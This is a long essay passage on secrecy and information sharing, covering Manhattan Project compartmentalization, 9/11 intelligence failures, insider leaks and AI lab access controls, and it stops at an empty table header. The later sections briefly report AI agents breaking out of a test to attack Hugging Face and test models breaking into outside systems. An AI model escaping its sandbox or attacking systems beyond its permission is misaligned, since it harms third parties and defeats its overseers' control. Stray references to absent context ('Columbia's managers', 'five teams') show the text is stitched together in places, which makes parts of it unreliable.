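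His statement that people at Oak Ridge had never heard of any of this is also too strong if it refers to the whole site. In *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue*, a letter to a nuclear engineering journal, Callihan (1985) says he is confident that the designers of another Oak Ridge plant, K-25, recognized the danger early and guarded against it. Callihan was writing forty years later to credit former colleagues, so his account should also be treated with some caution. But the two accounts are compatible, because under Groves's rule one plant could understand a hazard while another a few miles away did not.

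Knowing the physics did not make people safe either. The world's first four accidental chain reactions, discussed in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021), all happened at Los Alamos, where the staff understood the danger better than anyone. Louis Slotin, who guided safety experiments for K-25 in early 1946, died after the fourth accident in May of that year.

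Oak Ridge fits the definition of structural secrecy, even though the Army restricted the information deliberately. Nobody meant to withhold a safety warning from the plant. But the Army's rule separated the people at Los Alamos who knew the physics from the people at Oak Ridge who handled the containers, so nobody combined what the two groups knew and recognized the danger until Segrè visited the plant for another purpose.

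### The Franck Report and the petition

The scientists' objections to using the bomb on Japan met several obstacles, and organizational structure was only one of them. In the spring of 1945, Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass it to Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). In June, Szilard and several colleagues in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote the Franck Report, which called for a demonstration of the bomb before any attack. Four scientists who understood the weapon, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised the government's Interim Committee on the bomb. They considered a demonstration and rejected it, writing that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

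Szilard then drafted a petition and sent a version dated July 3 to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his cover letter of July 4, he pointed out that the world condemned Germans for their silence about Nazi crimes. His early drafts opposed any use of the bomb. The final version, dated July 17, was narrower. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it.

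At Oak Ridge the petition spread quickly until the military stopped it, saying it implied that the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller decided not to circulate it. He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it and that he was ashamed of giving in. But in his July 2 reply to Szilard, copied to Oppenheimer, Teller gave his own reasons. As Wellerstein summarizes it, Teller thought that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal, and that the cause worth fighting for was an end to secrecy about the broad issues. The letter does not rule out pressure from Oppenheimer, but Teller's later account is too simple.

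Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who gave it to Kenneth Nichols, an officer under Groves, and Nichols passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, when he sent it to Stimson's office. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6. According to the museum's account, Stimson was still in Europe with Truman when the petition reached his office. But Wellerstein describes notes of an August 2 meeting in Stimson's office, where Stimson took part in an argument about what to publish after the attack. His absence therefore can't fully explain why he never read the petition.

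The delay was deliberate. The museum concludes that Groves and the military made every effort to keep the petition from Truman, and Groves's conduct toward Szilard fits this. On July 4 he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask about the adviser's 1943 meeting with Szilard. According to *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, Groves could have charged Szilard with espionage if he had mentioned secrets at that meeting. The letter's date shows that Groves began this inquiry while Szilard was still collecting signatures, although the museum places it after the bombings. The petition's file also contains two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left their jobs. Gene Dannen, who published the petition's text, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

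Compartmentalization also kept most people on the project from objecting to the bomb's use, because they did not know they were building one. Groves probably did not intend this effect. The number of signatures on the petition is therefore weak evidence of what the workforce would have thought had they known. Sending the petition straight to Truman would have bypassed Groves, but machine operators at Oak Ridge still would not have known what their machines were for.

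Delivering the petition promptly might have changed nothing. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos who liked the idea of the petition, felt the military had made its decision long before. Truman's advisers had already rejected a demonstration. The petition asked the president to weigh moral and political consequences differently, whereas Segrè's question corrected a technical mistake. Truman could have read the petition and still gone ahead.

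### What the secrecy protected

The project did need security. Its most damaging known leak came from Los Alamos, the most open site, where Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the theoretical division, passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Feynman, who lived in the same dormitory, borrowed Fuchs's car to get to Albuquerque when his wife was dying, and learned only later that Fuchs had used it to carry secrets out. D'Agostino (2021), interviewing Wellerstein for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that Fuchs's spying undercuts the claim that the project was the war's best-kept secret.

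Groves could fairly say that open discussion gave a spy more to steal. But Fuchs needed to know a great deal about the bomb to do his job, so he would have had valuable secrets even if Groves's rule had been strictly applied. The rule limits what an honest or careless employee can reveal about other people's work. It protects much less against a trusted expert at the center of the project, such as Fuchs, who was not stopped by keeping Oak Ridge ignorant of how neutrons behave in water.

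Outsiders could work out some of what the Army guarded. When seven Indian scientists visiting the United States in early 1945 asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee, security officers looked for a leak. The visitors, annoyed, replied that any technical person could have deduced what the Americans were doing.

The project produced a bomb in about three years, but this does not show that compartmentalization helped, because no second project with the same money and people worked in the open. Oak Ridge also does not show how often the rule hid a danger. Segrè's visit revealed one hazard that might have gone unnoticed, and Feynman later described it. Other hazards may have passed without an accident or a witness. Wartime also made it unusually harmful to explain either too much or too little. The scientists believed they were racing Germany, so a delay to explain the physics to every worker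 would have mattered more than in an ordinary factory. At Oak Ridge the delay was short, because only a few people needed to understand a few facts about neutrons, and the colonel took five minutes to decide to let Feynman explain them.

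## What changed when intelligence agencies moved from need-to-know to need-to-share?

American intelligence agencies were still using a version of Groves's rule on September 11, 2001, when al-Qaeda hijackers killed almost 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission found that different parts of the government had held clues to the plot. Its vice chairman, Lee Hamilton, said that "'need to share' must replace 'need to know'" (Nextgov, *9-11 Commission stresses info sharing*, 2004).

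The clues had stayed in stovepipes, reporting lines that carry information up within one unit but not across to others. The CIA gathers intelligence abroad, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and the FBI investigates terrorism and other crimes at home. In 2001, each agency had its own databases and security rules.

### The CIA and the two hijackers

In December 1999 the NSA learned that suspected al-Qaeda members planned to meet in Kuala Lumpur. The CIA tracked one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, to the meeting and found out in January 2000 that he had a US visa. In March the agency learned that a second man, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles on January 15. Both later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

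Between January and March 2000, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six internal cables about the men's travel, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005). The readers ranged from junior staff to managers, and some were on loan from the FBI and NSA. None had the men added to the State Department's watchlist, although the CIA had reminded its field offices in December 1999 to list suspected terrorists. The names went on the list on August 24, 2001, 18 days before the attacks. Mihdhar had left the United States in June 2000, so an earlier listing might have kept him from returning on July 4, 2001.

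An FBI officer working at the CIA tried to tell the FBI about the men's travel. The officer drafted a message on January 5, 2000, but nobody sent it, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. The same day, a CIA officer told several CIA offices that the FBI already had the information. Anyone who read this had good reason not to pass the information on, but the Justice Department's Inspector General could not establish whether anyone had actually given it to the FBI. Justice Department investigators found the unsent draft only in February 2004, when they noticed its title in a list of documents, according to the Inspector General's *Two September 11 Hijackers*. The people involved told investigators they remembered nothing about the draft, CBS News reported.

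Five FBI employees worked in the CIA's bin Laden unit, in part to keep the two agencies in touch. One supervisor tried to read every cable and could not keep up. His successor did not think that was his job, and a third employee chose what to read mostly by subject line. Nobody had put their duties in writing. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that many CIA managers believed these employees were responsible for informing the FBI, but that most staff on loan from other agencies thought they were there to do the CIA's work.

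The best chance to correct the mistake came at a meeting in New York on June 11, 2001. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes the meeting using invented first names. "Jane", an FBI analyst, showed three photographs from Kuala Lumpur to FBI agents investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the destroyer USS Cole. The agents asked why the pictures had been taken and why the people in them were being followed. Jane had found NSA reports on the Kuala Lumpur meeting, but they were marked not to be shared with criminal investigators without permission. "Dave", a CIA analyst, knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him and he did not volunteer the information. He later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information, while Jane had assumed he would speak up if he knew anything.

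Another FBI analyst, working at the CIA, found the old cables that summer after a colleague suggested she look for them in her free time. On August 22 she and Jane learned that Mihdhar was back in the country. Jane asked the New York office to find him but marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to act. It assigned one agent, who had never worked on a counterterrorism lead.

### Warnings from Phoenix and Minneapolis

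The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) examines a memo that Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote on July 10, 2001. Williams thought bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He asked headquarters to list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other agencies and seek visa information on applicants. The managers he addressed did not see the memo until after the September 11 attacks. Williams did not predict suicide pilots and was more worried that someone would plant a bomb on a plane. The 9/11 Commission doubted that his memo would have exposed the plot, but thought it might have made the FBI take the next warning it received more seriously.

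That warning came in August from Minneapolis, where Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying, was paying to train on a Boeing 747 simulator. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The FBI agent on the case suspected a hijacking plan and wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. When a headquarters agent complained that the Minneapolis office was trying to alarm people, a Minneapolis supervisor agreed and said he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center. The headquarters agent answered that this was not going to happen.

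On September 4, headquarters sent other agencies a summary of the facts of the case that omitted the Minneapolis agent's belief that Moussaoui planned a hijacking. Columbia's managers, by contrast, had received a conclusion without the doubts about it.

The Commission found no evidence that the FBI's acting director or its head of counterterrorism heard about Moussaoui before the attacks. The acting chief of the Minneapolis office had declined to appeal above the supervisors he was dealing with. As with the Thiokol engineers' warning, mid-level managers overruled this one and their superiors never received it. The CIA's director, George Tenet, received a briefing on Moussaoui on August 23, but considered it the FBI's case and raised it with neither the FBI nor the White House.

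### How much was the law to blame?

Officials blamed many of these failures on "the wall", their name for the rules that separated intelligence work from criminal investigations. The rules grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 1978 in response to FBI spying on political figures and dissidents in the 1950s and 1960s. The act set up a special court to approve intelligence warrants. Courts and the Justice Department read the act as allowing these warrants only when their main purpose was to gather intelligence, so that prosecutors could not use them to avoid the stricter rules for criminal cases. In 1995 the department therefore limited what FBI intelligence investigators could discuss with prosecutors. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004), a study for the 9/11 Commission, examined how these rules were related to the failures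 of 2001.

The law was a real obstacle in the Moussaoui case. To search his laptop under FISA, the FBI had to show that he was probably an agent of a foreign power, which could include a terrorist group. French officials connected him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI lawyers did not think that was enough. Headquarters also stopped Minneapolis from opening a criminal case. No rule required this, but headquarters guessed that the FISA court might object to a parallel case. When headquarters gave up on the FISA warrant, the agents were free to ask prosecutors for an ordinary one, but witnesses said the idea did not occur to them.

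In the search for Mihdhar, people misread the rules. The 1995 procedures did not cover information from the CIA or NSA, or sharing between FBI agents. The notice on Jane's NSA reports originated with three surveillance targets in 1999, for whom the attorney general had required special care. The NSA found it too difficult to identify the affected reports, so it put the notice on everything it wrote about bin Laden. Even with the notice, Jane only needed to ask for permission to share the reports. She first asked in late August and got it. She still told a New York agent that he could not join the search or keep his copy of her request, and he wrote back that "someday someone will die".

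People had become cautious out of habit, even where no rule applied. In the 1990s an FBI deputy director had warned agents that talking to prosecutors without permission was a "career stopper". No notice restricted sharing what Dave knew, and he could have asked his superiors whether he could share it, but he didn't think that was his role.

People saw other clues but missed their importance. In May 2001, "John", a CIA official working at the FBI, reread the cables about the visa and the flight to Los Angeles with a colleague. He was worried about an attack in Southeast Asia and did not try to find out whether the men were in the United States. A Federation of American Scientists post, *the wall*, points out that Grewe's study implies that changing the law may not solve the problem if the law did not cause it.

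### The case against more sharing

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had described a similar problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called evidence of the coming attack "signals" and irrelevant or misleading evidence "noise". She argued that the United States had plenty of signals before Pearl Harbor, but that they became clear only after the attack. There was also much noise in the summer of 2001, when reports pointed to attacks in Saudi Arabia, Israel, Yemen and Italy. The president's daily briefings from January 20 to September 10 included more than 40 articles related to bin Laden.

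Richard Posner, a federal judge, made a related argument against the Commission's plan to centralize intelligence. He wrote in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) that governments cannot prepare for every unlikely attack, and that hindsight makes the one that happened look easier to foresee than it was. He also worried that central control would leave fewer competing views among the agencies.

The political scientist Amy Zegart put more weight on organization. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she counted 23 occasions when the CIA or FBI might have disrupted the plot, and blamed the agencies' failure to adapt their structures, incentives and cultures after the Cold War. According to The National Interest's *Blame Game at the CIA*, she thought the CIA Inspector General was wrong to focus on three officials when the failures were systemic. In the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report*, officers criticized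 in his report also disputed its facts and accused him of using cables selectively.

The CIA's Inspector General blamed poorly run procedures and a lack of broad analysis more than reluctance to share information. The agency had not examined how terrorists might use planes as weapons, and nobody there had put the threats of summer 2001 into context.

In early 2000, 50 to 60 people read the information, which supports the view that information alone was not enough. The New York meeting supports the Commission's view, because the agents there asked the right questions. Jane withheld NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents knew from an earlier case. The number of people who had the information therefore mattered less than whether it reached someone who could recognize its meaning. Nobody knows whether better sharing would have stopped the attacks. The Commission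 thought the FBI might have found the two men with more effort, but that it would also have needed luck.

### The reforms and their results

Congress changed the law first. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 required only that intelligence be "a significant purpose" of a FISA warrant. This and later laws removed barriers between intelligence and law enforcement and ordered agencies to share information on terrorist threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information*. But Sales (2010) points out in *Mending Walls* that other statutes, such as the Privacy Act, could still restrict sharing.

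The 9/11 Commission objected to need-to-know because the rule assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The Commission also noted that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. It wanted agencies to write each report first in a version that left out secret sources, so that many people could read it. Staff would be able to search other agencies' databases and ask for more detail, and the system would record who had looked at what.

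The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 adopted much of this plan. It created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies and gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines their terrorism reporting. It also ordered the president to build an Information Sharing Environment, a set of common rules and connected systems for sharing terrorism information across federal, state and local government. In January 2009 the Director went further and issued a directive that gave agencies a "responsibility to provide", which meant they had to let authorized staff at other agencies discover that a report existed. Anyone refused access could appeal.

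Auditors found that progress was slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, added terrorism information sharing to its high-risk list in January 2005. In 2008 it criticized officials for not defining what results the Information Sharing Environment was meant to achieve, which made progress impossible to measure. It removed information sharing from the list in 2017, crediting the agencies with substantial improvements.

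More sharing did not guarantee useful information. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee examined 13 months of reporting from fusion centers, the state and local offices that exchange threat information with the federal government. Officials had cancelled 188 of 610 draft reports, often because they contained nothing useful or might violate privacy rules. The subcommittee found that none of the reports had uncovered a terrorist threat.

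The reforms faced a clear test on December 25, 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb failed to go off properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him in November, and the government had separate intelligence about a plot in Yemen. A White House review concluded that analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had access to the relevant information but had not put it together. The reforms had opened up the databases, but nobody was clearly responsible for following up on the threat.

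### An example of overload

Sharing can make that job harder. In a hypothetical example, an office receives 10,000 reports, of which 10 matter. Its screening program flags 90% of the important reports and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which comes to 9 important reports and about 500 unimportant ones. The program classifies most reports correctly, but only about 1.8% of the reports it flags matter.

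If the staff have time to investigate 100 flagged reports and choose them at random, they can expect to find about two of the nine. The number depends on what the office changes:

| Change to the example | Reports flagged | Important reports flagged | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 9 | 1.8% |
| Twice as many reports, with the same 10 important | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Wrong flags cut from 5% to 1% | 109 | 9 | 8.3% |
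| A second, independent screen of the flagged reports | 33 | 8 | 24% |

The second screen saves a lot of work but is likely to discard one additional important report. An AI lab that sent every anomaly report to every team would face the same trade-off.

The example understates the value of sharing because it treats each report separately. Extra reports can also strengthen a weak one, as with the five teams' pooled signs, but only if someone has the time and the duty to compare them.

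### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Sharing also gave insiders more to leak. Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. Edward Snowden was a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the NSA, and Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard.

| Leaker | What came out | Controls that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Manning, 2010 | About 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports, through WikiLeaks | Limits on removable media; the State Department took its cable database off the military network; a 2011 presidential order required agencies to run insider-threat programs |
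| Snowden, 2013 | NSA surveillance programs, through journalists | The NSA required two people for some administrator tasks and planned to cut the number of administrators by about 90% |
| Teixeira, 2022–23 | Military intelligence, including on the war in Ukraine, through the chat service Discord | The Pentagon tightened control of top-secret papers and access to secure rooms, and set up an office to oversee the monitoring of users |

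The most direct harm from need-to-share came in Manning's case. The State Department had made its cables available on a military network so that other agencies could use them, and an analyst in Iraq could read reports from embassies all over the world. Manning used a download program to copy them in bulk, and nobody noticed in time. The Commission had proposed searchable databases together with records of who used them, but the government opened access widely before it could reliably detect misuse.

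Snowden's access depended less on the new policy, since any large network needs administrators with wide powers. The new controls were hard to put into practice. A 2016 review by the Defense Department's Inspector General found that the NSA had not fully carried out several of the changes it promised after Snowden's leaks.

Teixeira's unit had encouraged its computer staff to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered, much as Feynman had explained the calculations to his group at Los Alamos. The Air Force Inspector General criticized the briefings in 2023 because they included more secret detail than the staff needed and made it harder to question staff about what they were reading.

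His supervisors had seen him taking notes on classified intelligence and had told him to stop looking for material unrelated to his job. The Inspector General found that some people in the unit deliberately withheld the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. Those officials could have cut off his access months before his arrest in April 2023.

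## What do AI labs keep from their own staff, and why?

Like intelligence agencies, AI labs restrict what their employees can see because spies try to get in and insiders sometimes leak. Labs also have commercial rivals, and some of what they know could help a criminal do serious harm. The restrictions cover five main kinds of information. The last column of the table gives hypothetical examples of what a colleague without access might miss.

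| What labs restrict | Main reason | What a colleague might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts | A thief could run the model without the lab's safeguards | Odd behavior that appears only when someone examines the model directly |
| Architectures, the designs of the models | Rivals could copy them | A design change that makes the model's reasoning harder to follow |
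| Training methods | Rivals and foreign governments could save years of work | A scoring rule that teaches the model to cheat |
| Unreleased models | Leaks reveal plans, and outsiders could misuse a model before its safeguards are ready | A fault that the public version will inherit |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Details could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system | A sign that the model can do more than another team assumed |

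### The security case

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes the weights as an AI organization's crown jewels, because an attacker who had them could abuse the model almost without restraint. The report lists 38 distinct ways to attack them, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND advised labs to give fewer people access to the weights and to set up programs to detect insider threats.

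RAND extended this work to training methods and designs in July 2026. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a year's worth of these improvements would gain about as much as it would from tripling its computing power.

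Methods are also harder to protect than weights. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to attack these methods. The experts they consulted thought attacks that exploit people and sloppy procedures were highly feasible for every class of attacker, from petty criminals to states.

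The report's main answer is compartmentalization, which leaves fewer people and computers holding a complete method. It sets out five levels of protection. The first two are mostly ordinary business security with some need-to-know rules. The third adds formal classification of information, separate networks and a program to watch for insider threats. The fourth and fifth could require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The report leaves each lab to decide which secrets justify these measures. Its summary weighs security against productivity, but compartmentalization can also do harm by keeping a warning from reaching someone.

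*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the highest security level, which calls for data centers that could plausibly withstand the world's most capable state hackers.

### OpenAI's access rules

Most of the public evidence about access inside labs concerns OpenAI. In October 2023, the company said it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, VentureBeat reported. Earlier that year, a hacker had got into its internal messaging systems and taken details of its technology. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the New York Times. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were "locking down their technical operations", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024).

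In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", which limited employees to projects they had clearance for. For example, people working on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that even senior staff could not freely discuss their projects with one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the company vetted staff more strictly, and that it sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. All three outlets were relaying the Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence.

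OpenAI's own documents confirm the general policy. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires need-to-know access for any model with "High" capability, meaning one that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The company also promises to audit who has access. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes further controls on unreleased models, including encrypting the weights, having more than one person approve access, screening employees and monitoring for unusual activity. It also lists employees among the people who may alert the company to a safety incident, but they can do this only if they have enough information to recognize one.

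The rules changed again after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI tightened permissions and network access across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the access rules of 2025 may not last.

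The new controls apply need-to-know rules to software as well as people, and so far they restrict the models more than the staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes cutting the company's training clusters off from the internet and monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. OpenAI also tests whether its models can contact other agents it is trying to isolate them from. The extra monitoring should give the company more information about hazards, as long as whoever reads the alerts can pass them on.

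### Complaints that access was too broad

In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been raising concerns about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The story, which NDTV ran as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, cited five people familiar with the company's practices. They said employees had told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

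Their main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after that year's hack.

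Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments ("sandboxes") in which researchers test new models. Researchers often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes had made them less secure. This problem is close to structural secrecy, because the researchers who knew about the changes had no routine for telling the security engineers who would have understood why they mattered.

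Broad access is becoming more dangerous. The shared repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including the repository. Independent researchers also described bugs that let them read employees' internal communications, according to a New York Times story that ran in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

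Insiders are a risk too. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors had accused of stealing for China thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI. In October, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on an unproven charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that the engineer also used an AI tool for employees to look up documents about executives' visits abroad.

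OpenAI disputes that it is careless. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, such as the weights. It said the 2023 hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. It also said it has since restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. A spokesperson said OpenAI was one of the most targeted organizations in the world and that its recent actions showed its security program "doing its job". One person told Reuters that in August an executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

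The people who spoke to Reuters were anonymous, and some of what they described was in the past. But OpenAI, in the reply Reuters reports, did not deny that the shared repository existed or that many employees could read it. The story is also consistent with the reports of tenting, because a company can restrict who may discuss a project and still leave much of its code open to employees. That combination would be bad for safety, because an intruder or a dishonest employee could read the code, while an engineer worried about a model could not discuss it with the colleague who might understand the problem.

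### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and unpublished research

The evidence about Anthropic is thinner. According to Reuters, both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly because it attracts staff and encourages new ideas. In late October 2026, the startup Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records. If the startup's claim is true, Anthropic's staff were sharing sensitive model details in a form that RAND considers hard to protect.

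The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that Anthropic's access controls also failed in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used access Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected users.

Reporting on Google DeepMind concerns what researchers may publish more than what colleagues may see. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals. Protecting a method from competitors is a security reason for holding back a paper, but doing so because the paper makes a product look unsafe is closer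 to concealment.

Labs keep some of their safety research unpublished too. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said that papers about a problem were much harder to publish if they did not also offer a solution. Such a rule would hold back the papers that most resemble warnings. Researchers at Anthropic have described more freedom, with teams weighing a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Much work probably goes unpublished for similarly ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time or results too small to justify a paper.

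Publication limits affect a lab's own staff as well as outsiders. Any employee can read a published paper without clearance, and researchers elsewhere can find mistakes in it. When a lab keeps a safety result internal and also limits which employees may read it, it loses both benefits.

### How one rule can protect a secret and hide a hazard

One person can be enough to leak a project or notice a hazard in it. Suppose each employee with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking the project in a given year and a 1% chance of noticing a particular hazard in it. If *n* people have access and act independently, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.999^*n*, and the chance that at least one notices the hazard is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

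| People with access | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone notices the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |

With these invented figures, cutting access from 1,000 people to 200 lowers the risk of a leak by 45 percentage points and the chance of noticing the hazard by only 13. Cutting it again to 50 reduces the risk of a leak by far less and makes the hazard much more likely to go unnoticed. A lab that has hardly begun to restrict access can therefore gain a lot of security with little loss of safety, but each further restriction is a worse trade-off.

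The example assumes employees are interchangeable, but some are more likely than others to notice a hazard. A lab could limit access to the 50 most likely to notice one and lose very little. But need-to-know selects people by their task, and the 9/11 Commission objected that nobody can reliably tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Segrè's task at Oak Ridge, for example, had nothing to do with the safety of the containers.

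OpenAI's framework contains a partial remedy. Employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the recommendation made by the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews them, "subject to certain limits for highly sensitive information". The limits are reasonable because a detailed result about biological weapons could be dangerous, and the company should not send it to everyone who asks. But the most alarming results are likely to be among the most sensitive, so the exception may apply where a second opinion would be most useful. The clause does not define "highly sensitive" or specify who decides. Employees also have to know that there is something to ask about, and a summary may omit the detail that would have matched something odd in their own work.

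Need-to-know rules that restrict colleagues may also keep information from the people who approve a release. On paper they need not, because the Safety Advisory Group receives a report on each covered model's capabilities and can order further tests. The report must include any noteworthy observations that affect how to interpret the results, but someone has to recognize an observation as noteworthy first. People who cannot compare results may each find nothing to report, like the five teams that each saw one weak sign.

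### How compartmentalized are the labs?

Public evidence suggests that OpenAI compartmentalizes information unevenly. It guards its weights and some new models closely, but until recently it left much of its code and internal discussion open to a large part of its staff, which is far from Groves's rule. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier labs at about the third of RAND's five levels, enough to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. The break-ins at OpenAI suggest that even this rating may be too high. There is too little public evidence to make a similar judgment about Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

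Published policies do little to fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Vague phrases such as "may consider" made it difficult to predict what a company would do. Stelling and colleagues also caution that written commitments may not match practice, so a lab could be more open or more secretive than its policy suggests.

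The missing facts are basic: how many people can read the results of a given test, how often a lab refuses an employee's request for them, and whether the employee finds out that something was left out. Labs may not always know these facts themselves. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who would normally check whether a company's rules work as intended.

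## Who knew what, and when, in the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into computer systems belonging to other organizations. Both companies later published dated accounts, which make it possible to compare when something happened with when people found out. Five points in time matter most: the event, the first record of it, the moment someone understood it, the moment decision-makers knew, and the moment outsiders heard. Each kind of failure leaves a gap in a different place:

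- With no monitoring, there is no record, or it starts late.
- With unread logs, a record exists but weeks pass before anyone understands it.
- With a failed hand-off, someone understands but decision-makers don't find out.
- With slow disclosure, decision-makers know long before outsiders do.

The table also covers two cases with fewer known dates. One is OpenAI's access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance program mainly for people over 65. The other is an incident in a test of Google's Gemini models with the security company Irregular. "Unknown" means that no document discussed in this section gives a date.

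| Incident | Event | First record | First person who understood it | Decision-makers knew | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
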